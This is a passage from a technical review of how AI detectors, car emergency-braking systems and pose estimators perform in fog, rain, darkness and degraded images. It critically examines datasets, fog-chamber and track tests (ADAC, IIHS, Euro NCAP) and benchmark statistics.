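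The dataset's weather labels are open to dispute. Four commercial AI models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI matched them on 72% to 76% of 700 pictures. Some of the disagreements are probably the models' mistakes, but fog, dust and wildfire smoke can look alike in a single picture.

Chen and colleagues also tested their XWOD-trained detectors on three other collections without further training. The table shows their best results.

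| Test collection | Published baseline, mAP50 | YOLOv8m trained on XWOD, mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| RTTS (hazy scenes from China) | 40.4% | 63.0% |
| DAWN (web pictures of four kinds of weather) | 32.8% | 59.9% |
| WEDGE (pictures from an image generator) | 45.4% | 61.1% |

Chen and colleagues warn that the baselines for these seemingly large gains used different detectors, training data and test procedures. A controlled comparison would train the same YOLOv8m on an equal number of clear pictures and test it on the same three collections. There may also be an error in the RTTS results, where YOLOv8m and YOLOv26m have identical precision and recall but different mAP50 values (63.0% and 55.0%).

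After training on XWOD, YOLOv8m scores lower on XWOD's test pictures (54.7%) than on any of the other three collections. Detectors usually do best on pictures like those they trained on, so XWOD's pictures are probably harder. A score on one field dataset therefore can't be used as the baseline for measuring a drop in score on another.

### Small objects from a fixed camera

A fixed camera can record the same place in different weather. In *Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025), van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues recorded grassy dunes from a height of 30 m every day from March to December 2023. They used data from a nearby weather station to find periods of wind, rain and haze, then checked the videos by eye. Most of the people, vehicles and animals in the videos are less than 20 pixels across.

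The study compared YOLOv8, which processes one colour picture at a time, with TYOLOv8, a version that processes three grey pictures taken one second apart so it can use movement. Both were trained only on pictures of ordinary weather. A shift of a few pixels greatly lowers the IoU of such small boxes, so the scoring enlarges them to at least 15 pixels a side and counts a detection as correct at an IoU of 0.25 or more.

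| Subset | Frames | Mean object size | YOLOv8, mAP | TYOLOv8, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,046 | 12.0 pixels | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Wind above 35 km/h | 99 | 15.2 pixels | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Rain, about 5 mm/h | 79 | 19.2 pixels | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Haze | 245 | 19.3 pixels | 0.59 | 0.81 |

YOLOv8 appears to do better in rain and haze than in clear weather. Its score in rain may be 0.61, the highest figure in the paper's text, compared with 0.56 in clear weather. The clear subset has smaller objects, and 39% of them were filmed at ground level in other places. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not find a relationship between the weather and YOLOv8's performance.

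Comparing objects of similar size removes part of the problem. For objects under 10 pixels, YOLOv8's score falls from 0.65 in clear weather to 0.42 in haze, and TYOLOv8's falls from 0.81 to 0.66. For objects of 20 to 30 pixels, both models score higher in haze. Larger objects tend to be nearer, with less haze in front of them, so they should lose less accuracy. But that does not explain why they score higher in haze than in clear air, which must come from other differences between the subsets.

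The comparison between the two detectors is much more reliable, because both processed the same frames. TYOLOv8 scores higher in every subset, by 0.11 in rain and 0.33 in wind. Van Lier and colleagues also call TYOLOv8 resilient to bad weather, but for rain this claim is based on only 79 frames, apparently from a single sequence of fairly light rain.

### How a chamber makes and measures weather

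Fog chambers are closed halls where nozzles spray fine droplets to make fog and overhead sprinklers make rain. PRISSMA, a French project on the safety of automated vehicles, lists halls in France, Germany and Japan, among other facilities. ADAC, the German automobile club, has tested complete cars in a weather hall.

Optical instruments measure visibility. A transmissometer sends a beam over a known length L and measures the share t that arrives, which gives β = −ln(t)/L. If 55% of the light arrives after 10 m, β is 0.06 per metre and visibility is 50 m by the 5% definition. Smaller instruments measure how much laser light nearby droplets scatter, so they sample the fog in one spot.

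Rain rate is the depth of water that would collect on flat ground in an hour, so 20 mm/h is 20 litres per square metre per hour. Rain falling at the same rate can be made up of many small drops or fewer large ones, since a 2 mm drop holds as much water as eight 1 mm drops. A disdrometer records the sizes and speeds of the drops. TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign* describes using one alongside a sensor that measures visibility up to 2,000 m.

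Fadl and colleagues recorded their MuFoRa dataset in CARISSMA, a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. A parked vehicle carried stereo cameras and lidar. In front of it stood a ball, a car and a pedestrian dummy, at ten marked distances from 5 to 50 m. When the team set the sensors up again on another day, their positions matched to within about 8 cm. The dataset has 90 sequences:

- 30 in dry air, at each distance in normal light, in dim light with headlights and in darkness
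- 50 in rain, at each distance and at rates of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 mm/h
- 10 in fog, one at each distance

The team filled the hall with fog until visibility fell to about 8 m, then recorded for about 10 minutes as the fog cleared and visibility rose to 100 m. Each picture has a time stamp that links it to the measured visibility, so a tester can select pictures taken at any visibility in that range.

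The reading fluctuates because fog moves when it meets the cold floor and walls, so Fadl and colleagues recommend averaging it over at least 30 seconds. The fluctuation matters most in dense fog. For a dummy 10 m away, a visibility of 10 m means a transmission of 0.05. If visibility along the camera's line of sight were 15 m instead, the transmission would be 0.14, nearly three times as much. Cerema, a French public agency, prioritized thermal stability and even lighting in the new weather hall it planned to open in Clermont-Ferrand in October 2024.

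### YOLO11 and DETR in measured fog and rain

Fadl and colleagues ran YOLO11x and DETR, an early transformer detector, on a sample of the pictures. Both models were trained on COCO and used a confidence threshold of 0.5. The table shows confidence scores for the dummy under the conditions they report as severe, with dry air for comparison. A dash means no detection.

| Condition | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
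|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | – | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | – | 0.87 |
| Fog, 100 m visibility | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, 30 m visibility | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, 10 m visibility | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

When visibility drops from 30 m to 10 m, transmission over a distance of 10 m falls from 0.37 to 0.05, but YOLO11x's confidence in detecting a dummy at that distance falls only from 0.89 to 0.83. Its confidence is lower, at 0.72, for the same dummy at 50 m in dry air. A nearby figure covers so many pixels that the detector can detect it with very little contrast. Across all conditions, both detectors' confidence fell noticeably beyond 30 m.

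DETR seems the better detector in heavy rain. Fadl and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the reason could be its attention mechanism, which relates every part of the picture to every other part. However, confidence does not measure accuracy, and the two detectors' confidence scales may differ. YOLO11x's 0.51 at 80 mm/h is barely above the threshold, so it would count as a miss at a threshold of 0.55, while a lower threshold might turn some of the dashes into detections. A fair comparison would set each detector's threshold on clean images and count false positives, which confidence scores for a single dummy do not show.

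The evaluation provides little independent evidence. The 20 pictures it used for each dry or rainy sequence are nearly identical, so they amount to about one trial of one dummy in one set of clothes. One success in one trial puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 95%. There was only one fog run at each distance, so the data cannot show how much results vary between runs.

### What chambers leave out

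The droplets in a fog chamber may differ in size from those in natural fog. When droplets are much larger than the wavelength of light, the extinction coefficient β is about 2πNr², where N is the number of droplets per cubic metre and r is their radius. A visibility of 50 m needs about 380 droplets of 5 micrometres radius per cubic centimetre, or four times as many of half that radius. An ordinary camera records almost the same loss of contrast in both fogs. A thermal camera may not, because it detects radiation with wavelengths longer than the smaller droplets, which therefore block less of it. A chamber with very fine droplets could therefore overstate how well thermal cameras work in natural fog of the same visibility.

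Cerema controls droplet size as well as visibility at its older fog and rain platform. It can produce fogs with small or medium droplets, both within the natural range, and has worked on adding the larger droplets of sea fog.

Fog chambers are also short, so a 50 m hall cannot hold a pedestrian 60 m from the camera. Denser fog can give a closer pedestrian the same contrast as a distant one, but not the same size in the image. For example, transmission is 0.17 both for a person 30 m away in 50 m visibility and for one 60 m away in 100 m visibility, but with a focal length of 1,000 pixels the first is 57 pixels tall and the second is 28.

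Indoor rain tests often start at rates that are rare outdoors. The lightest rain in MuFoRa, 20 mm/h, is four times as heavy as the real rain that van Lier and colleagues recorded. Large drops that fall only a few metres may not reach full speed, which would shorten their streaks. Fadl and colleagues cite the lack of wind and dust as another gap, and plan to add moving targets, cyclists and groups of people.

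A fog chamber has one background, so a model can do well there even if it can't handle other places. *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) discusses a network that classifies weather from lidar data. The network was trained on parked vehicles and mannequins in a chamber and did well on test data from the same chamber, but getting similar results in moving traffic is not straightforward.

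A dummy must also resemble a person to every sensor in the test. Christian Meltebrink, who developed an outdoor test for farm machines, says in Future Farming's *How safe are autonomous agricultural machines* that a simple mannequin has human proportions but doesn't reflect light as skin does. The University of Lincoln's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) tests farm robots with real people, on a straight path 10 to 20 m long in a setting such as a strawberry tunnel. An observer marks each of the robot's responses as correct or incorrect. For safety, the robot must pass an offline test before this one.

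### An outdoor stand that waits for the weather

Chambers usually produce one kind of weather at a time. In *REDA*, Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022) object that this leaves out realistic combinations, such as wind with rain. They built a test stand in a German field and ran it day and night. Like a chamber, the stand keeps the place, the target and the target's path constant, but the weather changes naturally.

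The stand moves the target, a child-sized dummy, at up to 2.3 m/s. Each sensor system's yes-or-no output should indicate whether a person is in its set detection area. Every 6 milliseconds, the stand stores the dummy's position and this output. A test starts every three hours, and also when the weather station registers conditions such as rain or fog. Over 250 days, this produced more than 6,000 measurements for each of 15 systems, which included lidar, radar, ultrasonic sensors and stereo cameras.

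REDA stands for real environment detection area, the area covered by all the dummy positions at which the system reported something. Testers compare this with the set area and calculate two main scores:

- the share of positions inside the set area at which the system reports an object, which corresponds to recall
- the share of positions outside it at which the system reports an object, which measures false alarms

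The shape of the detected area matters too. Meltebrink and colleagues measure its compactness as 4π × area / perimeter², which is 1 for a circle and lower for ragged shapes. In their examples, a radar and a stereo camera each covered 20 m², but the radar's compactness was 0.16 and the camera's was 0.82. The radar's area was in separate pieces, and a person could stand undetected in the gaps between them.

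Their detailed example is a lidar that scans in a single plane. With visibility below 200 m, its detected area grew well beyond the set area, because it was reacting to the fog as well as to the dummy. This makes its recall hard to interpret. A system that reports an object whenever there is fog would have perfect recall, and testers cannot tell from a yes-or-no output whether the dummy or the fog caused a report. They could separate the two by running the stand in the same fog without a dummy.

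Meltebrink and colleagues look for weather that affects a sensor by finding measurements whose area is more than one standard deviation from the mean. In a normal distribution, about 32% of measurements fall outside that range by chance, so this test can only suggest which conditions to investigate. The stand also can't control the weather, so it may record hundreds of runs in drizzle and few in dense fog. A foggy run may also differ from a clear one in sun angle and temperature. The method would work for a camera with an AI detector, but the published example gives little information about how such a detector performs.

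### Whether synthetic scores predict real ones

Synthetic tests would be enough for many purposes if they predicted real results. The main evidence on whether they do comes from segmentation rather than detection. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on clear Cityscapes images both on Cityscapes with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and on the real images in ACDC. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. The square of this correlation is the share of the variation in real scores that a linear fit to the synthetic scores explains.

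| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers need not collect pictures in bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats this argument, again for segmentation. The results for single conditions do not support such a broad conclusion. Synthetic fog is a poor guide to which model is best in real fog, probably in part because ImageNet-C's fog does not thicken with distance. Synthetic frost, which overlays pictures of ice crystals, does better. The weak result for night is even less surprising than the one for fog, since the brightness corruption makes pictures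 lighter.

The overall correlation of 0.76 may also have little to do with weather. Stronger models tend to score higher on every test, so their scores on clean images might predict their ACDC scores just as well as their scores on corrupted images do.

A high correlation also does not mean that synthetic and real fog lower scores by the same amount. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 on synthetic fog and 30, 25 and 20 in real fog. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is right, but every synthetic score is twice the real one. The synthetic test could be used to choose between these models, but not to decide whether a vehicle may drive in fog.

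Evidence on the size of the loss is harder to find, because most comparisons change the scenes along with the weather. ACDC has different streets and a different camera from Cityscapes, so a model can score lower on it even without bad weather. The test of AegisBench's detector on real night images has the same weakness, since those images show cities, unlike the training images.

MuFoRa's recordings could be used to test synthetic fog directly. A tester could take a dry picture of the dummy at 30 m and use the known distances to add synthetic fog for a visibility of 50 m. The tester could then run the same detector on this picture and on real pictures taken when the instrument measured 50 m. The scene, dummy and camera would be the same, so with equal lighting, any difference in the detector's results would come from errors in the synthetic fog or in the visibility measurement.

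## Braking tests with pedestrian dummies in fog, rain and darkness

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a vehicle when it detects an imminent collision. Testers check it by driving a complete car towards a pedestrian dummy. Because this tests the sensors, software and brakes together, the result is closer to what matters for safety than a detection score, but a collision does not show which part of the car failed.

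### Between detection and braking

An AEB system's sensors must first register something ahead. Its software must then classify it as a person, track it over several frames, predict that its path will cross the car's and decide to brake. Finally, the brakes and tyres must stop the car in the remaining distance. A delay at any step can lead to the same collision, and some causes are unrelated to the weather. Föll (2026), in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, describes tests by the German inspection company DEKRA of cars with slightly misaligned cameras and radar.

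A car at 30 km/h covers 8.3 m per second. It needs about 3.9 m to stop if it slows at 9 m/s² on a dry road, and 5.8 m if it slows at 6 m/s² on a wet one. If a dummy walks across at 5 km/h and would meet the middle of a car 1.8 m wide, it enters the car's path 0.65 seconds before the impact, when the car is 5.4 m away. If the system brakes at that moment, with no delay, the car stops in time on the dry road but hits the dummy at about 8 km/h on the wet one, even though the detector may have worked perfectly in both cases.

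To avoid the second collision, the system has to brake while the pedestrian is still beside the car's path. But many people who walk towards a road stop at the kerb, so a system that brakes earlier also brakes needlessly more often. Manufacturers choose different compromises, so two cars with identical detectors can get different results.

Testers can narrow down the cause by recording the sensors' output during each run. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues (2026) did this for the Spanish test company IDIADA in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. They fitted a production-grade camera and a long-range radar to a robot-driven saloon car, then compared the objects each sensor reported with the target's true position, which satellite positioning measured to within 2 cm. Their detection rate is the share of a sensor's outputs that include an object close enough to the target, so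 it doesn't depend on the car's brakes.

At night the camera detected the target less often and made larger errors in estimating its distance and speed. The radar's performance hardly changed, as one would expect of a sensor that emits its own radio waves. But the tests focused on car targets rather than pedestrians and used only one sensor of each kind. When a car crossed from the side, neither sensor detected it early enough for a useful comparison, because both had a limited view to the side.

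Perez and colleagues also changed the target's speed and heading, which should test the braking decision rather than the sensors. Some of these changes also affected the sensors. For example, the camera detected the target car less often at 100 to 150 m when the car stood at an angle. So a tester can't assume that the braking decision caused a failure just because the change was meant to test that decision.

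### Six cars in a weather hall

In April 2026, ADAC published a test of six complete cars in artificial rain and fog, held in the engineering company AVL's hall in Roding, Germany. ADAC varied the density of the rain and fog, and in one case shone a lamp through the fog to imitate a low sun, according to Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes*.

Each car drove at 30 km/h towards one of two targets, an adult dummy that crossed its path at 5 km/h or a stationary dummy car with its rear lights on. Interia's *Ważny system zawodzi przy złej pogodzie* reports that ADAC planned three runs for each case but stopped after two if both had the same result. The table combines details from Interia, Kurier and Aktuálně.cz's *Může se řidič v mlze spolehnout na senzory?*

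| Car | Sensors | Score | Behaviour in difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA | Camera, radar | 92% | Stopped even in dense fog, but once broke off its braking for the dummy |
| Nio EL6 | Camera, radar, lidar | 88% | Reacted too little or not at all when visibility was below 20 m |
| Tesla Model Y | Cameras | 78% | Warned the driver but did not brake |
| Subaru Impreza | Stereo camera | 77% | Informed the driver of limited visibility and switched off |
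| VW T-Roc | Camera, radar | 65% | Stopped working in dense fog |
| BYD Seal | Camera, radar | 38% | Hardly reacted in heavy rain or dense fog, and gave no warning |

No car passed every test case. In dense fog, most failed to respond to the crossing pedestrian and to the stationary car. The Subaru responded to neither, according to avto.info's *100-odstotno delujoča asistenca ne obstaja*.

The cars failed for different reasons. The Mercedes had detected the dummy, since it started to brake, but it then stopped braking for no apparent reason. Interia reports that this happened in light fog with rain, which is easier than the dense fog in which the same car did well. Vezess' *"Megvakul" a legtöbb modern autó, ha ez történik* (2026) instead describes needless braking for a phantom obstacle, but the other reports agree that the dummy was there. When the Tesla warned its driver, its software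 had presumably also detected something but did not brake for it. The Subaru had switched its system off. The BYD is the only car for which the reports give no clue, because it neither braked nor warned its driver.

Even in dense fog, lost contrast may not fully explain the collisions. At a visibility of 20 m by the 5% definition, 22% of the light from an object 10 m away still arrives, and a car at 30 km/h can stop in much less than 10 m. In the MuFoRa recordings, YOLO11x detected a dummy at 10 m when only 5% of the light arrived. The comparison is rough, since visibility in ADAC's fog may have been well below the 20 m limit, and YOLO11x processed images from a parked vehicle. A braking system also has to avoid false alarms, so it may need stronger evidence than a detector that only draws boxes. Still, the dummy may have been detectable in some of the runs that ended in a collision.

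A car's sensors did not reliably predict its score. The Nio, the only car with lidar, came second. The CLA, the T-Roc and the Seal all combine a camera with radar, but they scored 92%, 65% and 38%. Both cars without radar did better than the T-Roc. One of them was the Tesla, although US regulators have investigated the company's driver-assistance software over crashes in poor visibility.

Lidar and radar may still help in fog despite these results. The six cars differ in software, brakes and tyres as well as in sensors, and the Nio might have done worse without its lidar. Measuring lidar's contribution would require testing the same car with the lidar on and then off. The T-Roc's failure in dense fog is puzzling because fog barely weakens radar waves. One possible reason is that its software brakes for a radar target only if the camera also detects it.

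The percentages probably give credit for warnings as well as braking, since the Tesla scored 78% although it failed to brake in the harder cases. Avto.info is therefore probably wrong to treat the CLA's 92% as its reliability and conclude that the car hit the dummy in the other 8% of cases. Two or three runs are also too few to measure reliability that precisely. By the calculation given earlier, two successes in two runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. If the majority of runs decided each case, a car that hits the dummy three times in ten would still pass with a probability of 78%. The one-point gap between the Tesla and the Subaru is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between the CLA's 92% and the BYD's 38% is much too wide to attribute to the small number of runs, especially as the BYD failed in many different cases.

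### Reflective clothing at night

Two series of tests found that some reflective clothing makes an AEB system fail, even though such clothing makes pedestrians much easier for drivers to see. Dagens PS's *Livsfara* cites figures from the Swedish insurer Folksam showing that a driver using dipped headlights sees a pedestrian in dark clothes at 20 to 30 m, and one with a good reflector at up to 125 m.

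The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published the first of these tests in January 2025. Its researchers drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a crossing dummy in dark, white or reflective clothing. One outfit had reflective strips on the body and limbs, like those on road workers' clothing. They ran the tests in the dark and at two levels of street lighting. The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in more than 80% of their runs. In conditions where they slowed down for other clothing, they tended not to slow down for the strips. The Subaru avoided the dummy in all but one run.

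ADAC's October 2026 test covered six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. According to Städtische Allgemeine Zeitung's *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten*, a reprint of the club's press release, the testers first found the highest speed at which each car still avoided a dummy without reflective clothing in the dark, in each scenario. They used that speed as the reference and then changed the dummy's clothing.

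| Dummy | Clothing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary safety vest | All six cars avoided a collision |
| Adult | Standard workwear, as worn by builders, police and rescue crews | Nearly all detected the dummy far too late or not at all |
| Child | Dark clothes | All six cars detected the dummy |
| Child | Reflective clothes and a school bag | Nearly all failed |

The Mercedes was the only car to detect a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. However, Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that the Mercedes warned too late for the adult in workwear or braked without fully preventing the collision.

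Each car had its own reference speed, so the test compares each car only with itself, and ADAC warns against comparing the six directly. A car that fails at 50 km/h could still be safer than one that passes at 30 km/h.

Testing at the limit makes the method sensitive, since a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m further if it brakes a tenth of a second later. However, a car may owe its highest successful speed partly to luck and could fail a second run with the dummy in the same clothing. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because all six cars passed the safety-vest runs, and failing to detect the dummy at all is more than a small delay. But the press release does not give the number of runs, so the size of the effect for any one car is uncertain.

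wallstreet-online's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* reports that ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers, cause the problem, which would explain why a vest did not. ADAC places the fault mainly in the software that classifies road users rather than in the sensors. tv3.lt's *ADAC bandymas atskleidė pavojingą automobilių saugumo sistemų trūkumą* reports that the problem may affect cars with and without radar. But a bright strip can also saturate a camera's pixels, and the published results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

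A simple experiment would cover the strips on the trousers with matt tape and leave those on the jacket exposed. If the cars then braked, the trouser strips would be the cause of the earlier failure to brake. The child's school bag and reflective clothing also need to be tested separately, because ADAC added them together.

Reflective clothing is still worth wearing. AEB matters only when the driver has failed to react, and a driver who sees someone from 125 m away has far more time to react. ADAC judges that the benefit of reflective clothing clearly outweighs the risk. In a Finnish review cited by Dagens PS, crash investigators concluded that a reflector would probably have saved 9 of 23 pedestrians who died in darkness or twilight without wearing one.

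### How well a dummy stands in for a person

All these tests rely on the car's software treating the dummy as a person. Standard dummies have a human outline and reflect light and radar waves realistically. Many also have moving legs, because a walking person's legs move at different speeds from the trunk, which creates a characteristic pattern in radar measurements. ADAC's weather test used one such commercial product, an adult dummy on a motorised platform, according to the supplier's page, 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*.

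The dummy's resemblance to a person is least certain when testers change its appearance. Perez and colleagues left such changes out of their study because detection software learns from real people, and nobody can guarantee that it will still classify an altered dummy as a person. In the clothing tests, a car might therefore fail to recognise a dummy in workwear but recognise a real road worker in the same clothes. The runs in dark clothes do not rule this out, because they only show that cars can recognise the dummy in dark clothes.

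Tests with dummies could also overstate how well a system works. The dummies move in a straight line at a constant speed, and manufacturers know exactly what they look like. Real pedestrians hesitate, run, carry things and walk in pairs. A manufacturer that tunes its software to the standard dummy could earn a good result without improving detection of people who move differently.

Testers could check both possibilities without putting anyone in front of a moving car. Volunteers dressed like the dummy could walk past a parked test car at measured distances while a computer records the objects the car's sensors report. If the software recognised the volunteers as often as the dummy, the dummy would be a fair substitute for a person in detection tests under those conditions. The experiment would not cover the decision to brake, which depends on the car's speed.

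### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, has tested AEB since 2014. Its tests use fixed speeds and positions in good conditions, so manufacturers can optimise cars for them. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues, 2026) describes research that led the organisation to change this approach.

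Palao and colleagues tested four cars in a standard scenario, in which a pedestrian dummy crosses from the far side of the road, and changed one detail at a time. They added traffic cones, a speed bump or a parked car. They also dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, kept its legs still, placed a second pedestrian next to it, or partly hid it behind a cyclist. Some cars that scored well in the standard scenario braked much less after a small change, such as adding cones along the road. Changes to the dummy's speed, direction or starting position caused large drops in performance more often than changes to its appearance or surroundings. Palao and colleagues call the work exploratory and qualitative, so it doesn't show how common such failures are among new cars.

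They also found that performance dropped when the system had less time to react, for example when a hidden pedestrian would be hit a quarter of the way across the car's width instead of at the middle. In the 30 km/h example, the pedestrian then enters the car's path 0.32 seconds before impact instead of 0.65 seconds.

The new rules took effect in January 2026. For frontal and lane-departure collisions, they divide the points roughly as follows:

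- About 80% are for the standard range of speeds and impact positions, which is wider than before.
- About 10% are for an extended range with harder cases, such as higher speeds.
- About 10% are for robustness layers, which are controlled variations on a standard test.

A car can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it gets at least 50% of the available points in that scenario's standard range. Otherwise, good results in the variations could make up for poor basic performance.

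Euro NCAP checks the layers in two ways. For layers that concern the braking decision, such as a small change in the target's speed, the manufacturer predicts the car's performance and Euro NCAP verifies the prediction with randomly selected track tests. It chooses one layer at random for each scenario, and the car fails that layer if it does worse than predicted.

The other layers cover perception in rain, fog, dirt, ice, darkness at 1 lux (far dimmer than a normally lit street), low sun, headlight glare and clutter, as well as hidden targets and changes in the target's type or appearance. For these layers, Euro NCAP relies mainly on manufacturers' own data, usually collected on public roads. It can ask for a track test of darkness, headlight glare, clutter or hidden targets, but its plan includes no track test for weather or low sun. Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance as long as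 the function remains available.

Palao and colleagues give practical reasons for this arrangement. Different laboratories must be able to repeat the tests with the same result and at a reasonable cost, and Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 cars in 2025. Palao and colleagues accept that the programme is not fully independent where it depends on manufacturers' data, and call this a transitional measure. They also acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can still earn a moderate to good rating, because the layers carry so few points. Euro NCAP expects to give robustness more weight in later versions of the rules, the next of which is planned for 2029.

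ADAC objects to the reliance on manufacturers' data. Interia reports that the club ran its weather test partly to check whether such data can be trusted. One of Palao's co-authors works for ADAC, so the two organisations are not simply opponents. The weather test shows that cars differ widely in fog and rain, and that a laboratory can test this repeatably. It does not show that any manufacturer supplied false data, because nobody has published manufacturers' data for the same cars and conditions.

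The hall test also has limits as a model for a rating. It used only one speed, 30 km/h, in a hall of about 1,600 m². In Euro NCAP's draft plan, cars approach crossing pedestrians at up to 60 km/h, which requires four times the stopping distance and a longer run-up, with even fog throughout. A reasonable compromise would be to check the manufacturers' evidence with a few random hall tests at low speed. Euro NCAP already checks predictions this way for the layers that concern the braking decision.

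Requiring a function to remain available is a weaker part of the design. In ADAC's test, the Subaru's system switched itself off in poor visibility and informed the driver, which ADAC considered exemplary. The BYD gave no sign of a problem and hardly reacted to obstacles. If a manufacturer had to show only that the system stayed on, the BYD's behaviour would count as better than the Subaru's. Evidence on performance in bad weather should therefore include how often the car braked for a person at a stated visibility or rain rate.

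Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the software that decides when to brake, without paying for better sensors in every car. Their evidence covers only the layers they could test on a track. They did not test fog, rain or changes in appearance, and they expect these to affect perception significantly. Their own night results also suggest a need for better cameras, at least in cars that depend on a camera in the dark.

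### Legal requirements for braking at night

Legal requirements for AEB are less demanding than Euro NCAP's. Wallstreet-online reports that all newly registered cars in Germany have needed AEB that detects pedestrians since July 2026, but that the legal requirements do not cover reflective clothing. Palao and colleagues describe robustness to small variations as largely outside the scope of regulation.

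The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 in April 2024. It requires nearly all new cars and light trucks to have AEB that detects pedestrians in both daylight and darkness and brakes for them at speeds up to 45 mph (73 km/h). To pass the official tests, the car must avoid touching the dummy.

The 2024 text gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the US, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. The rule's official tests take place in clear weather, so a car could pass every night test and still fail in rain or fog like that in the Roding hall.

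## Estimating human pose from degraded images

An emergency braking system only has to detect that a person is ahead, but a drone that follows arm signals also has to locate the person's shoulders, elbows and wrists. Limbs cover far fewer pixels than the trunk, so blur, noise and fog erase them first. A pose estimate can therefore be wrong even when the system has detected the person.

### How pose estimates go wrong

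Four failures are common:

- The system misses the person and returns no keypoints.
- A joint drifts. Many keypoint networks produce a heatmap for each joint, which gives every position in the picture a score, and report the position with the highest score. Blur and noise flatten the peak, so the highest score can end up several pixels away or on another object, such as a branch beside the arm.
- Left and right swap. A left arm looks much like a right arm, so the network has to tell them apart from other cues, such as the face. Depth images don't show a face, and the drone software that Pandey and colleagues tested includes a step that swaps the joints back if the network has mirrored them.
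- A limb attaches to the wrong person, typically when people overlap and the edges between them fade.

A skeleton with drifted, swapped or misattached joints still looks complete. The only possible sign of the error in the output is a drop in the confidence scores.

The usual score, OKS, can also understate how serious a left-right swap is. Suppose a system swaps a person's left and right shoulders, elbows and wrists but places the other 11 keypoints perfectly. If the arms are far enough apart, the six swapped keypoints score almost zero and the OKS is about 11/17, or 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5 this counts as a correct pose, although a drone following the person's signals would turn the wrong way. Tests of a system that reads gestures should therefore score the gestures as well as the keypoints.

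### Misses inherited from the detector

A top-down system looks for joints only inside the boxes that its person detector draws, so it can't estimate the pose of anyone the detector misses. The share of people whose pose it gets right is the share the detector finds multiplied by the share of those whose pose the keypoint network gets right. In AegisBench's strongest smoke, YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in SARD. If a keypoint network then got the pose right for 90% of those people, the system would be right for only 35% of everyone in the images.

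A tester who supplies ground-truth boxes, drawn by annotators, would measure a figure much nearer 90%, though probably a little lower because the people a detector misses tend to be the hard cases. Ground-truth boxes also hide two smaller problems. A detector's box can fit badly and cut off a raised arm, and many keypoint networks return a full skeleton for a box with nobody in it.

If a detector drew its boxes on clean images, those boxes also hide the people it would miss in corrupted ones. This probably happened in *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021), the first systematic benchmark of pose estimation on corrupted images. Its top-down tests on COCO reused the detection boxes from the paper that introduced HRNet, a widely used pose network. With those boxes, the HRNet-W32 version scored 74.4 on clean images and averaged 53.0 on corrupted ones. With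 ground-truth boxes, it scored 76.6 and 53.3.

The advantage of ground-truth boxes therefore shrank from 2.2 points to 0.3 on corrupted images. If the detector had processed the corrupted images, it would have missed more people, and the advantage should have grown. Under Gaussian noise, the reused boxes even scored slightly higher than the ground-truth ones, 51.3 against 51.1. For comparison, Faster R-CNN's box AP fell by half when Michaelis and colleagues ran it on COCO images with the same 15 corruptions.

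The comparison between top-down and bottom-up systems is unfair because the bottom-up system had to find everyone in the corrupted image, while the top-down system started with boxes that probably came from the clean one. HRNet-W32, the top-down system, kept 71% of its clean score, and HigherHRNet-W32, a related bottom-up system, kept 59%. The boxes could account for some or all of the 12-point gap.

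A better test would run the person detector on every corrupted image and score the pose estimator twice, once with the detector's boxes and once with ground-truth boxes. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the detector contributes to the drop in accuracy.

### Fifteen corruptions on three datasets

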